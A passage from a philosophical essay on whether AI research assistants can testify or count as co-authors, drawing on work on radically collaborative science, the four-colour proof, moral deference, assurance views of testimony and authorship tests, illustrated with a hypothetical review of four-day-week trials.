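Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* describes a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, that listed 5,154 authors, far more people than were on Hardwig's team. A significant number had died before it appeared, and many had not contributed to the research or the writing, or even read the paper.

Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg argue that some research, which they call radically collaborative, has no author. Specialists at many institutions each do a part, and nobody has a central view from which to put the parts together. Their examples include climate models and drug trials run at many hospitals. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Scientific Collaboration and Collaborative Knowledge*, the argument relies on the fact that people in these projects have to use local expertise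 and make judgments that depend on context. A doctor at one hospital might count a patient's headache as a side effect of the drug while a doctor at another would not. No one can vouch for the result if thousands of such decisions can't be reconstructed.

A large workforce alone does not create this problem. Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, produced mathematical tables by giving the calculations to workers, including unemployed hairdressers, who needed only to add and subtract. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg count Prony as the author, perhaps with the mathematicians who helped him set the calculations, because they controlled the method and could defend or correct the tables. An AI assistant that screens trials is more like the doctors than the hairdressers. It has to decide, for example, whether a firm that closed on alternate Fridays had a four-day week, and the researcher may never learn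 that the question came up.

Habgood-Coote thinks that Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg are partly right. Perhaps nobody can answer for a radically collaborative paper, but everyone who worked on it still deserves credit. The remedy would be to name contributors, writers, spokespersons and guarantors instead of authors. If nobody can guarantee the whole paper, the guarantor's place could be left empty so that readers can see this, which they can't from a list of 5,154 names.

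#### Blame for malpractice

Yet blame usually falls on an individual. Wray, who doubts that scientists can know things by extending their thinking into their collaborators, points out that when a team member is found to have fabricated data, the others insist that the fault is that person's, not the team's. This suggests that even close teams have clear lines of individual responsibility.

Pritchard replies that his view predicts individual responsibility. If one scientist's thinking extends into a colleague's work, the resulting knowledge still belongs to the first scientist. A colleague who makes up results is not part of what explains the team's successes, so when the others discover the fraud, they learn that fewer people were part of the process than they had thought. He accepts that Wray's cases challenge anyone who attributes knowledge to the group itself.

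Sprevak (2022) finds this reply unsatisfactory in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*. He imagines the head of a laboratory who has relied on a human research assistant for so many years that the assistant's work is part of the head's own thinking. The assistant then becomes bored or too ambitious and starts to falsify data. Because the assistant is still part of the process, the head's own thinking has gone wrong and we ought to blame the head, but we actually blame the assistant.

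Sprevak's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The natural explanation for our reaction is that the assistant is another person who chose to cheat. If the assistant is an AI, the head of the laboratory may have no such person to blame.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had to decide whether to depend on a machine's reasoning long before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needed five colours. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking the arrangements and showed that none of them could occur in such a map.

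Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians could mean by a proof. They had expected to be able to survey a proof step by step, and nobody could do that with the computer's part. If they accepted the theorem, they were relying partly on an experiment, because whether a computer has run correctly is an empirical question.

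Tymoczko compares this with a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. Simon gives them proofs at first but later only announces results, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in an argument. Tymoczko thinks an appeal to a computer has the same form, but is more respectable because we have evidence that computers are reliable.

Critics thought he had exaggerated the change. Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how we check it, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on empirical beliefs, such as the belief that someone had made no mistakes in a long hand calculation. Both replies seem right, but neither removes the dependence. Georges Gonthier reduced it in 2005 by completing a version of the proof that a general proof-checking program could verify, so mathematicians no longer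 had to trust a program written for this one problem.

People still credit the theorem to Appel and Haken, although the computer did checks that they could not have done. They had worked out why the checks would settle the question and could defend that part of the argument. In version 3, the assistant also decides what would settle the question, as AI systems did in some of the mathematical proofs of 2026.

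### Knowledge and understanding

Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof because it established that four colours are enough without giving them much sense of why. The philosopher Alison Hills gives an account of what they were missing in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Suppose that *p* is true because of *q*. On Hills's view, someone who understands why *p* is true can, at least to some extent:

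1. follow an explanation of why *p* is true that someone else gives;
2. explain in their own words why *p* is true;
3. draw the conclusion *p* from the information *q*;
4. draw a similar conclusion, *p′*, from similar information, *q′*;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when told that *p* is true;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when told that *p′* is true.

Suppose the shorter week raises output because rested staff make fewer mistakes. A researcher who has only read this can repeat it, and may even know it. A researcher who understands it can work out that a similar change, such as longer breaks, might also raise output, and can recognise the same explanation when a trial finds that longer breaks did raise output.

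Hills argues that testimony passes on knowledge more readily than understanding. If a reliable person tells us that *p* is true, we can come to know that it is, and if they add that *q* is the reason, we can come to know why. But being told this doesn't give us the ability to work out similar cases, just as being told how a bicycle stays upright doesn't give us the ability to ride one. A good explanation can help us develop that ability, though we have to do some of the work ourselves.

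Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding is a matter of knowing. If she is right, enough testimony might supply understanding, but a single sentence from an assistant would not.

The distinction makes Hardwig's first answer much less strange. Perhaps he does know that a quark is a fundamental particle, and we are troubled because he doesn't understand it. The distinction also explains why the researcher in version 3 can be well placed to believe the conclusion but not to defend it. Warrant requires nearly all the abilities on Hills's list. An examiner who asks why the result would not hold in a hospital is testing the fourth ability, and the researcher cannot answer by saying that the assistant is usually right.

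*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that language models pass on information whose reasons people worked out earlier, and that when many people settle for reliable answers without the reasons, they have less incentive to understand anything. The first claim is out of date, since AI has now proved theorems that nobody had proved before. That makes the second more pressing, because there may be no person who already understands the reasons and can explain them.

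### Moral and philosophical questions

Hills is mainly concerned with moral questions. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes the friend, whom she knows to be reliable. Nobody would object if she had asked a reliable friend whether a mushroom was poisonous, but many people feel that something is wrong with settling a moral question this way.

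One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. We can test a mushroom expert without knowing anything about mushrooms, by seeing whether people who follow the expert's advice fall ill. Any similar test of a moral adviser would rely on our own moral judgment.

Hills's explanation does not depend on this difficulty. Even if Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, she doesn't understand why. She can't justify her view to others, and when she turns down a steak, she does it because of what her friend said, not because of anything about animals. Hills thinks acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an act right, so we should seek moral understanding and not just true moral beliefs.

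David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people sometimes have a duty to defer. Suppose someone has to act now and knows that another person's moral judgment on the matter is more reliable than their own. If they follow their own judgment, they increase the risk of wronging somebody. It seems self-indulgent to make other people bear that risk for the sake of one's own moral understanding. Enoch accepts that someone who has to defer may lack something valuable, but thinks this doesn't make deferring wrong.

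Enoch's argument is convincing when someone has to act. It supports Eleanor much less if she publishes an essay on the ethics of meat, because her readers want the reasons and she has none to give.

Deference on philosophical questions has a similar weakness. Someone who learns from a reliable source only that free will is compatible with determinism has gained very little of what people want when they ask whether it is. Philosophers also disagree about most of these questions, and Hardwig's own rule when experts are divided is to suspend judgment. Deference on the four-day week is different, at least for an employer, who may only need to know whether to close on Fridays. A researcher who publishes on the four-day week owes readers more than the conclusion.

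### When the other party is an AI

Scientists already publish conclusions that rest on data they have not seen and methods they could not use. Many of the 99 physicists, for example, lacked most of the reasons for their conclusion. If this is legitimate, lacking most of the reasons can't be a decisive objection to the researcher in version 3 either.

But for each part of the physicists' result, somebody had presumably done the work and could explain it. In version 3, people ran the trials, but perhaps nobody judged that the large trial should outweigh the small one. If a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, it matters whether an assistant can be that someone.

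DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that language models don't understand anything on Hills's account or two others. DuVall also argues that they can't contribute to a group's understanding, because they can't recognise their dependence on its other members. The first claim is doubtful, because Hills's account lists abilities and current models have many of them, at least judging by their answers. But even if the assistant understands its conclusion, a researcher who has to defend the paper doesn't gain that understanding just by accepting the conclusion.

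Human colleagues also have some reason to trust each other's work when they can't check it, because a physicist who fabricates data, for example, can lose her career. An AI assistant may have no stake in being right and no reputation of its own. It may therefore lack the ambition that led Sprevak's research assistant to cheat, but it also lacks the fear of disgrace that keeps many people honest. The company behind it has a reputation and a commercial interest in people relying on its product. Hardwig's first exception, for experts with an interest in the outcome, could apply to the company even if it doesn't apply to the model.

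People can also trust a source that has nothing at stake. Appel and Haken's computer had no reputation to protect, but mathematicians came to accept its work because they knew what the program was supposed to do and could rerun the checks. A researcher who can't rely on an assistant's character needs evidence of that kind about the specific task, because an assistant that is good at finding papers may still be bad at weighing them.

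Asking an AI for its reasons may help less than asking a colleague. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites evidence that people may trust an AI merely because it appears to explain itself, even when the explanation's content is random and unrelated to the output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets conditions for relying on these systems without assuming that they have beliefs or intentions. One condition, epistemic humility, resembles Hardwig's demand that an expert not overestimate what she knows. Another is epistemic access, the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. An assistant could partly provide this by listing every trial it considered, the weight it gave each one and the passages it relied on. Unlike Morris, who could only start walking east, the researcher could then find the trial the assistant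 had misread.

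## Testimony, instruments and whether an AI tells or only indicates

Morris found the tower because a stranger told him where it was. If he had used a compass to find east, nobody would have told him anything. An AI research assistant produces sentences, as the stranger did, but it is also a product that a company built and sells, like the compass. Whether it is more like the stranger or the compass affects who has to defend the researcher's conclusion when somebody challenges it.

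### A speaker and a thermometer

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, describe a father, Sam, who checks his daughter for fever with a thermometer that reads 38.2°C. Sam also asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and she says it is. He now has two beliefs that he did not work out for himself. His belief about the fever is an instrument-based belief, because he relied on a device's reading. His belief about the clinic is a testimony-based belief, because he accepted what someone told him.

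The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that these beliefs are supported in different ways. Sam's belief about the fever is only as good as his own grounds for relying on the thermometer, such as its past accuracy or the maker's reputation. His belief about the clinic also depends on how well Penny formed hers, because she can be careless in a way that even an inaccurate thermometer can't. If she was guessing, his belief is worse for it, however good his reasons for trusting her.

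Ernest Sosa thinks the difference between testimony and instruments matters much less, because people and instruments both give us knowledge by reliably indicating the truth. Freiman and Miller reply that instruments are reliable only because people keep them so. Even atomic clocks drift, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures produces standard time from a weighted average of several clocks, and its staff recalibrate any that stray too far from the others.

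Philosophers also disagree about what Sam needs before he can reasonably believe Penny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, who trace their view back at least to David Hume, hold that he needs positive reasons to think her report is reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a source of justification in its own right, so they typically allow Sam to believe Penny unless something counts against what she says.

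Whether an AI assistant testifies makes little difference to a reductionist, who thinks the researcher needs evidence of its reliability either way. It could matter a great deal to an anti-reductionist, because if the assistant's answers are testimony, a researcher who has never tested it might be justified in believing them by default. Since so much would depend on the classification, we need to know what a speaker provides that could justify believing her without a test.

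### What a speaker adds

Richard Moran defends the assurance view of testimony in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. On this view, when Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this gives him a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence.

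Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, develops a similar view by asking what can go wrong when one person tells another something. Suppose a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon, but he doesn't accept that this gives him any reason to believe it. He has slighted her, unless he doubts something else, such as her watch, which he saw her bang against a lamp-post. If he had overheard her telling someone else, he could have ignored her without slighting anyone. The woman also takes on a burden by telling him, because he can demand a reason from her if someone challenges his belief, and criticise her for misleading him if she has none.

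An assistant's answer does badly on the first of these tests, because a researcher who ignores it doesn't slight anyone. It seems to do better on the second, because an assistant will usually give a reason if asked why it favoured the large trial. But Hinchman's speaker is obliged to give a reason and is at fault if she can't. On the assurance view, an AI's answer is testimony only if the AI can take on that kind of obligation, and few philosophers think it can.

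Even between people, some assertions come without an assurance. In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel gives the example of a student answering a question in a written exam. However confident the student is, nobody is supposed to treat the answer as settling the matter. An assistant's answer may be more like the student's than like Penny's remark, since the person who asked for it still has to check it.

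The main objection to the assurance view is that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it true. In an example that Nickel takes from Krista Lawlor, Serena assures Henrik that the leftovers in the fridge are still edible. If she is lying or careless, her guarantee doesn't protect him from food poisoning. Nickel describes the partial answer that people take more care over a claim when they know they may have to defend it. But that makes the assurance valuable mainly as a sign of reliability, and an AI assistant might be just as reliable for some other reason.

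Jennifer Lackey, who devised the case of Morris, judges testimony by the reliability of the statement, not by the speaker's state of mind. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who accurately teaches the theory of evolution without believing it. The pupils can gain knowledge from the lesson even though the teacher lacks it. This seems to allow machines to testify too. Freiman and Miller report that the philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why an instrument can't testify if a testifier needn't believe or know anything.

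Lackey restricts testimony to persons because they have intentions, desires and motives. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the case of the teacher, whose beliefs make no difference to what the pupils learn. If we drop it, an assistant's answer can be testimony as long as it is a reliable statement. But Lackey also places a requirement on the hearer, so a researcher would still need some reason to think that the assistant's statements about trials of working hours are reliable.

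### Is there testimony without a responsible speaker?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that an AI only indicates and does not tell. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell, but we are relying on a correlation we have noticed ourselves. When a person says the same thing, we can use what they said as a premise, and they are responsible for it.

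Sparrow and Flenady think that a machine can't assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it produces, and that its outputs can't justify a belief until a person vouches for them. Koskinen raises a related problem for science in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. On the usual account, trust between scientists requires agents whom others can hold accountable, but scientists now depend in the same way on AI applications, which are not agents.

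The parrot is a poor model of current AI's ability to act. Sparrow and Flenady allow that ChatGPT can report that a red thing isn't green, but object that it can't stop when a light turns red. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and AI agents routinely act on their own outputs. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that nobody can hold the car responsible if it fails to stop. That reply is reasonable, but it makes their case depend on responsibility rather than on the limits of what the machine can do.

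The best objection concerns airport announcements. An employee who announces over a loudspeaker that a flight has moved to another gate is making an assertion. Freiman and Miller ask why the same words over the same loudspeaker should not count as an assertion when a computer produces them. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way in both cases. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses such cases and suggests that passing on knowledge may require only that some state carrying the information reliably causes the sentence, whether or not that state is a belief.

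Sparrow and Flenady answer that we overlook the testimony gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machine already, as the airport has here. This is less reassuring when the machine is a research assistant. Airport staff know which flight has moved, but perhaps nobody at the company behind the assistant has ever considered whether a four-day week raises output.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) instead defends AI testimony on the grounds that people rely on AI outputs and adjust their trust to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the AI's track record. The paper treats this as judging a speaker's credibility. However, people also stop trusting a bathroom scale that has been wrong before, so adjusting trust in this way doesn't show that they regard the AI as a speaker.

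In the programme of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Peter Graham describes an argument by Cappelen and Dever that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), think we should take the idea of chatbot assertion seriously but find the objections to it weighty. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, suggests that the dispute is so hard to settle because philosophers have several conceptions of assertion, and AI outputs satisfy them to different degrees. If so, it is more useful to ask which features of assertion matter for a given purpose. For authorship, the main one is that a speaker has to answer for what she says.

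### New categories

Freiman and Miller propose a category between assertion and a mere reading. On their definition, a machine's words are quasi-testimony in a given context if two conditions hold:

1. People designed and built the machine to produce this output in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony to those who receive it.
2. The output conforms to a norm that is borrowed from, or sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in that context.

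They reject the stricter requirement that a machine must be capable of insincerity, since an airport computer would fail it. Some machines might meet it, though, such as a call centre recording that tells callers they are third in line because its designers think this number will keep them from hanging up.

Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and argues that the concept of "quasi-testimony" is therefore unnecessary. A more serious problem is that the definition fits the airport system better than the research assistant. The airport system's designers knew what kinds of announcement it would make and what would make each one correct. Nobody designed the assistant to produce the sentence "a four-day week raises output", and it isn't obvious whether that sentence has to meet the norm for a search result, a summary or a published finding.

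Freiman has also proposed a third kind of belief, technology-based belief, alongside the instrument-based and the testimony-based. It comes from a non-human source, as an instrument-based belief does, but its content arrives in ordinary language, as testimony does. Freiman (2024) later calls an AI's output "AI-testimony" if it states something, if no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and if it seems to the recipient like a human's words.

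These definitions describe the assistant's answers quite well, but they don't establish when we should believe those answers. Bell's main complaint in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) is that new definitions leave this hard work undone and can get in its way. Bell imagines a student who asks several language models why the Soviet Union collapsed, picks one of the essays and hands it in. The professor sees that an AI wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition. Research done with AI usually reaches readers this way, after someone has selected the output and put their name on it.

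### What could justify relying on the answer

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning, the technique behind current language models. Duede argues that this justification differs from the justification for relying on either instruments or experts.

Some instruments use a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron frees more until there is enough charge to detect. People can rely on such a process before they understand it, as alchemists did when they tested for acids with litmus. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that scientists can justify from known principles. Duede thinks that a deep learning model has neither kind of support, because no direct physical cause connects the world to its output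 and nobody can state the general principles that its learned procedure follows.

Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim, and trusting them also involves trusting their motives. Duede denies that we can justify relying on a deep learning model in this way. A good record isn't enough on its own, because a model that does well on test data may still fail on unusual cases the test did not include. An assistant that assesses drug trials well, for example, might go wrong on trials of working hours, where staff always know which group they are in.

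A user can reply that an assistant's track record need not be the only reason to trust its answer. Unlike a Geiger counter's click, the answer can come with passages and arguments that a person can check. Duede accepts that a model's opacity doesn't matter where scientists can verify its outputs independently. The problem then applies only to what nobody verifies, which in version 3 is every trial outside the researcher's sample.

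Bell suggests setting the categories aside and reasoning about an AI by analogy with a human testifier. If a feature of human experts makes them worth relying on, and an AI has a similar feature, we can infer that the AI is worth relying on too, unless a known difference between them undermines the inference. Someone choosing between two assistants could compare their track records, look for signs of bias and check whether other sources agree, as they would with two human experts.

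Bell's advice is sensible about what to believe, but much less helpful about who has to defend the belief. Bell recommends the approach only where the listed differences aren't relevant to the question. Those differences include sincerity, exposure to the consequences of error and the ability to be a target of resentment, which are plainly relevant to whether someone can pass responsibility back to the source.

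In an abstract for the UC Irvine conference, Ted Mark treats a language model's answer as an indirect report of what some human speaker would say, much as a friend might report a doctor's opinion. On his account, a user is justified in believing the answer if the speaker is an authority on the subject, there is an utterance in which the speaker asserts it, the model reliably reports what the utterance means, and the user has good reason to think that the model does so. In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill makes a looser version of the point, that we learn from a chatbot's reply what a lot of people say on a topic.

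Mark's account explains how an AI could pass on knowledge without knowing anything. Its weakness is the second condition, because a model can produce a claim that nobody has asserted, and then there is no speaker for it to report.

### Passing a challenge back

Nickel describes someone who believes that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library because his friend Frost told him. When Macy challenges him, he can cite Frost instead of searching the shelves. Frost then has to produce evidence or accept criticism for speaking without any. Philosophers call this passing the epistemic buck. McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only the people a speaker addresses can pass the buck, while Lawlor gives eavesdroppers the same right to challenge the speaker.

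Sam can't do this with his thermometer. If the doctor doubts that Sam's daughter has a fever, Sam has to answer alone. He can explain why he trusts the thermometer or take her temperature again, but the thermometer can't give reasons for its reading.

An assistant is a confusing case because a researcher can ask it to justify its own conclusion. If asked why the large trial should outweigh the small one, the assistant may reply that the small one had too few firms to rule out chance. But the researcher still has to justify the conclusion, and now has a second output to assess. Sparrow and Flenady use a distinction from John McDowell to argue that someone who answers a challenge with "the machine said so" has offered an excuse, not a justification. To justify the claim, they would have to give their own reasons for relying on the machine.

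The researcher also cannot pass the burden to the people whose writing trained the model. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of the human practice of testimony but not the standing of a testifier. An economist who wrote about overtime in 1995 may have influenced the answer without claiming anything about the four-day week.

Human sources can't always answer a challenge either. To show that human testifiers sometimes work like instruments, Freiman and Miller tell the story of Constable Azoulay, who wonders on patrol how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out her laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. The reply, that she is fine, comes back by the same route. If the constable objects that Betty was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly say that he is only passing on what he heard. But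 a source that can't defend a message does less harm when someone further back can, and the constable can follow this message back to Betty, who can answer him.

#### Whether the developer could answer

The developer is an obvious candidate for that place. Goldberg now accepts that the standards instrument makers follow give users legitimate expectations, so a maker's conduct bears on whether Sam's belief is justified. Freiman and Miller also credit him with an objection to going further, because the thermometer's maker may have given an assurance that the device is generally reliable, but not that Sam's daughter has a temperature of 38.2°C.

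A thermometer maker's general assurance is nearly as good as an assurance about a particular reading. If the maker promises accuracy to within a tenth of a degree, Sam knows roughly how wrong the reading could be. An assistant's accuracy varies much more with the task, but its developer could still publish, say, the share of eligible trials it misses when screening papers. A researcher could cite that figure to defend the screening, and the developer would have to answer for the figure if it was false.

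Developers can also answer for their design decisions. Car makers design speedometers to overstate speed for safety and liability reasons, and a driver can reasonably ask them why. Similarly, if a developer had set an assistant to favour studies from certain publishers, researchers could demand a reason. But the developer has no reason to give for the assistant's judgment that one trial of the four-day week outweighs another, because nobody at the company made that judgment.

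Sparrow and Flenady think a person can properly vouch for a machine without being able to fully explain how it works. It may be enough that someone whose judgment their peers respect has found the machine reliable over time. They also warn against making people answer for claims they could not have stood behind. That warning applies when we ask a developer to defend a finding about working hours, however much blame the developer deserves for a bad product.

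*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a different remedy, under which an AI system in high-stakes areas could assert or deny a claim only if it also supplied a certificate, a justification that auditors could check and the public could contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". The certificate would give challengers something to examine, but the paper leaves people responsible for vouching for the claim. It is also unclear what would certify a judgment about which trial deserves more weight.

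### The four-day week again

John Greco has outlined several models of how people learn from generative AI, according to the UC Irvine programme. One treats the AI as an external instrument and another treats it as an artificial agent. Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies. Different models may also suit different tasks that a single assistant performs.

In version 2, the researcher draws the conclusion from the assistant's summaries, which fit Mark's account well. The people who ran each trial asserted its results in print, so the assistant only has to report them reliably. If a reader asks how the researcher knows that sales rose at one of the firms, the researcher can point to the people who ran that trial, who published their results for any reader and have to defend them. This works only if the summary is accurate. If the assistant has turned output per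 hour into output per week, nobody who ran the trial made that claim, and the researcher has to defend it. The researcher can usually check this quickly by opening the original paper.

The screening is harder to defend, because when the assistant leaves out a trial, there is no sentence for anyone to question. Suppose the researcher writes that twelve trials met the criteria. None of the trials' authors said that, so the researcher is the first person to assert it and has to defend it as Sam would defend his thermometer reading, for instance by screening some of the papers again.

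In version 3, the assistant draws the conclusion too. If an economist has already drawn it in a review, the assistant's answer might be a report of her conclusion, and the researcher could refer challenges to her. But the conclusion would then be the economist's, and the researcher should cite her instead of presenting it as a new finding.

If nobody has drawn the conclusion before, the AI's answer doesn't rest on anyone's word, and the researcher who publishes it is the first person to vouch for it. Readers who challenge the conclusion can turn to the researcher, who can't refer them to anyone else. A human co-author who had weighed the trials could answer questions about the weighting. If an AI assistant weighed them instead, the researcher needs to be able to answer those questions, and checking a sample isn't enough for that.

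A researcher who can't defend the weighting could make a more modest claim. Sam can say that the thermometer read 38.2°C even if he isn't sure that his daughter has a fever. Similarly, the researcher could report that the assistant concluded that the shorter week raises output, and that it had agreed with them on most of the trials they checked. They could defend all of this, but it is only a claim about what the assistant produced. An employer who wants to know whether to close on Fridays would still have to decide whether to believe the conclusion.

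## Tests for telling a tool from a co-author

A researcher who reports only what an assistant concluded does not claim the conclusion as their own. Most researchers who use an assistant want to say that the finding is theirs and the assistant was a tool. That claim stops being believable somewhere between version 1 and version 4 of the four-day week study. Most of the editors who took part in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* (2026) agreed that journals should not credit AI systems as authors, but they struggled to say where assistance becomes delegation. One remarked that using AI to correct grammar feels very different from using it to draft an argument, which is true but does not address the uses in between.

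Philosophers, lawyers and journals have offered at least five tests:

1. Contribution: would a human who did the same work earn co-authorship?
2. Conception and control: who had the idea and directed the work?
3. Agency: can the helper form the intentions that authorship requires?
4. Answerability: can the helper take responsibility for the result?
5. Warrant: who can understand, justify and defend each claim?

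### The same work done by a person

The simplest test is to ask whether a person would earn co-authorship for the work the assistant did. Levy points out that researchers already ask language models for objections to their arguments and rebuttals to those objections, and that a person who provided good ones would earn co-authorship in some fields. If the work is the same, it seems unfair to withhold credit because a machine did it.

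This comparison needs a standard for people, and David Resnik and Zubin Master proposed one in *Criteria for authorship in bioethics* (2011). They say an author of a conceptual paper should contribute substantially to at least two of five tasks: identifying the problem, reviewing and interpreting the literature, formulating and evaluating arguments, responding to objections, and drafting the manuscript and approving the final version. A review of trials isn't a conceptual paper, but the steps are similar enough to try the standard on the four-day week review. The assistant in version 3 qualifies easily, because it interprets the literature and makes the argument. In version 2 it does part of one task at most, since it summarises the trials while the researcher interprets them.

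Pär Segerdahl, on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, argues that nobody contributes intellectually to research unless they can critically assess their own ideas. On this view, when ChatGPT produces an objection, the researchers who judge its merit make the real contribution. But students contribute ideas even when a supervisor judges them. Current AI systems also routinely test and revise an answer before giving it, which makes it harder to maintain that they can't assess their own work.

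Ordinary software is a more serious problem for the contribution test. A statistics program can take a second to fit a model that would once have taken a skilled person months. Robert Pennock notes in American Scientist (2024) that "computer" originally meant a person who did calculations. If a machine deserves the credit a person would have earned for the same work, some papers should have listed their software as a co-author decades ago.

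A defender can reply that calculating never made anyone an author. The hairdressers who added and subtracted for Prony's tables did not become authors by doing so, and a statistician earns co-authorship by choosing the right model rather than by doing the arithmetic. This reply works, but it limits the test to contributions that involve judgment. The assistant in version 3 still passes, because deciding that a large trial outweighs a small one is a judgment.

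Measuring how much the result depended on each contributor doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, describes a formal measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. It sets something's degree of responsibility for an outcome at 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If a committee votes 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote was decisive, so each voter gets 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six gets 1. But a power station also gets 1 if the study would have failed without electricity. The measure leaves out what contributors know and why they act, and degrees of authorship can't rest on causation alone, as Moruzzi argues.

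### Who had the idea and directed the work

Under a long-established test in US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceives the invention, regardless of how many hours anyone worked on it. Conception traditionally means forming a "definite and permanent" idea of the invention in working form. Someone who only builds what another person has fully worked out is not an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance applies the same test to inventions made with AI and treats the AI as a tool.

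Copyright law has a similar test for texts and images. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera made the picture, because he had chosen the costume and arranged the pose and the light. Moruzzi discusses two later cases in which other people did the work. A man who had directed the preparation of a map "in specific detail" was its author, although a printer drew it. A promoter who gave an animator only a general brief, and kept the right to approve the result, was not the author of the animation. The researcher in version 4 has a weaker claim than the promoter, who at least supplied the brief.

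Copyright protects the expression of an idea, though, so these cases are a better guide to who wrote the paper than to who reached its conclusion. Moruzzi notes that copyright also requires very little understanding from an author, while patent law requires more from an inventor. A conclusion is more like an invention than a photograph. Asking whether a shorter week raises output is not the same as having a definite idea of the answer, so the researcher in version 3 conceived the question and the assistant reached the conclusion first.

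The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the human a larger role in what he calls "distant writing". In Mirończuk's summary, the human is a designer who sets the requirements, selects from the model's text, and remains accountable for the finished literary work. This is quite convincing for fiction. A novelist who sets the plot and rejects forty endings before keeping one has made the choice that matters, because the ending doesn't have to match any fact.

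In research, this kind of control can weaken the case for a conclusion. Suppose the researcher has the assistant analyse the trials in ten different ways and publishes the analysis they like best. They have more control over the conclusion than if they had run one analysis and accepted the result, but less right to present it as a finding. Mirończuk raises a related objection to extending Floridi's account to research, arguing that design and final approval are not enough unless the researcher can also defend the claims.

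The discovery of pulsars is a harder case for the test. Pennock uses it to show what machines lacked. A radio telescope recorded the signals, but Jocelyn Bell had to recognise that they were not a glitch. Bell was a student on a project that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had planned and directed, and neither of them was looking for pulsars. If authorship belongs to whoever conceived and ran the project, the discovery was Hewish's, though many astronomers think it was at least as much Bell's.

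Bell seems to pass the test after all, because nobody conceives a discovery until someone recognises it. But this doesn't help the researcher in version 3, because the assistant is the first to recognise what the trials add up to. That puts the assistant closer to Bell's position than to the telescope's.

### Whether an author needs intentions

The artist Andy Goldsworthy covered a gallery wall with wet red earth and let it dry into a pattern of cracks. Moruzzi compares this work, *Red Wall*, with a dry lakebed that cracked in a similar way without anyone intending it. Only the wall has an author, because Goldsworthy intended to produce a work of a certain kind and can explain why he chose that earth and that room.

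The philosophers René van Woudenberg, Chris Ranalli and Daniel Bracker argue that ChatGPT's texts are like the lakebed in this respect. They think we can explain the texts by how the program estimates the next word, without supposing that it believes or intends anything. It can't promise or assert anything either, because both acts involve taking responsibility. Moruzzi also reports their view that we name authors so that readers can track a writer's record, decide how seriously to take a text, and know whom to ask for reasons, whom to praise or blame, and who should pay or receive compensation. They argue that naming ChatGPT as the author does none of this.

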